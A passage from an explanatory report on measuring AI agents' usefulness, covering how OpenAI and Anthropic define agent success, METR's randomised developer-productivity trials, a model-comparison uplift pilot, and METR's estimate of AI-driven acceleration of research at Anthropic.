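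OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are therefore hard to compare. Anthropic would count an agent that finishes four-fifths of a job and needs one correction as leading the work, but OpenAI would not count it as an unassisted success. Anthropic's definition is more useful for deciding whether to use an agent under supervision, and OpenAI's for judging whether the agent could do the work unsupervised.

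### How much faster people work

Records of tasks also can't show how much time agents save, because people spend time writing requests, checking results and repairing mistakes. The best way to measure the savings is a randomised comparison of people working with and without AI. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower.

METR began a second trial that August with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who expected to gain most were therefore the most likely to stay out, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so METR could no longer reliably tell how long they spent on each task. METR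 had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone an AI model and varying which one they get. Participants had eight hours of active time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training). People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model, released four months later, made them 1.8 times as fast. But this was a small pilot with a single task, and progress was unusually easy to see because a program can measure a script's speed immediately. The comparison also doesn't show how fast people would have been without AI.

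If agents speed up AI research, their gains could compound through the next generation of models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure this. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI. Agents may also be helping more with engineering and experiments than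 with new ideas. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's staff credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although they said that Codex had helped to produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.
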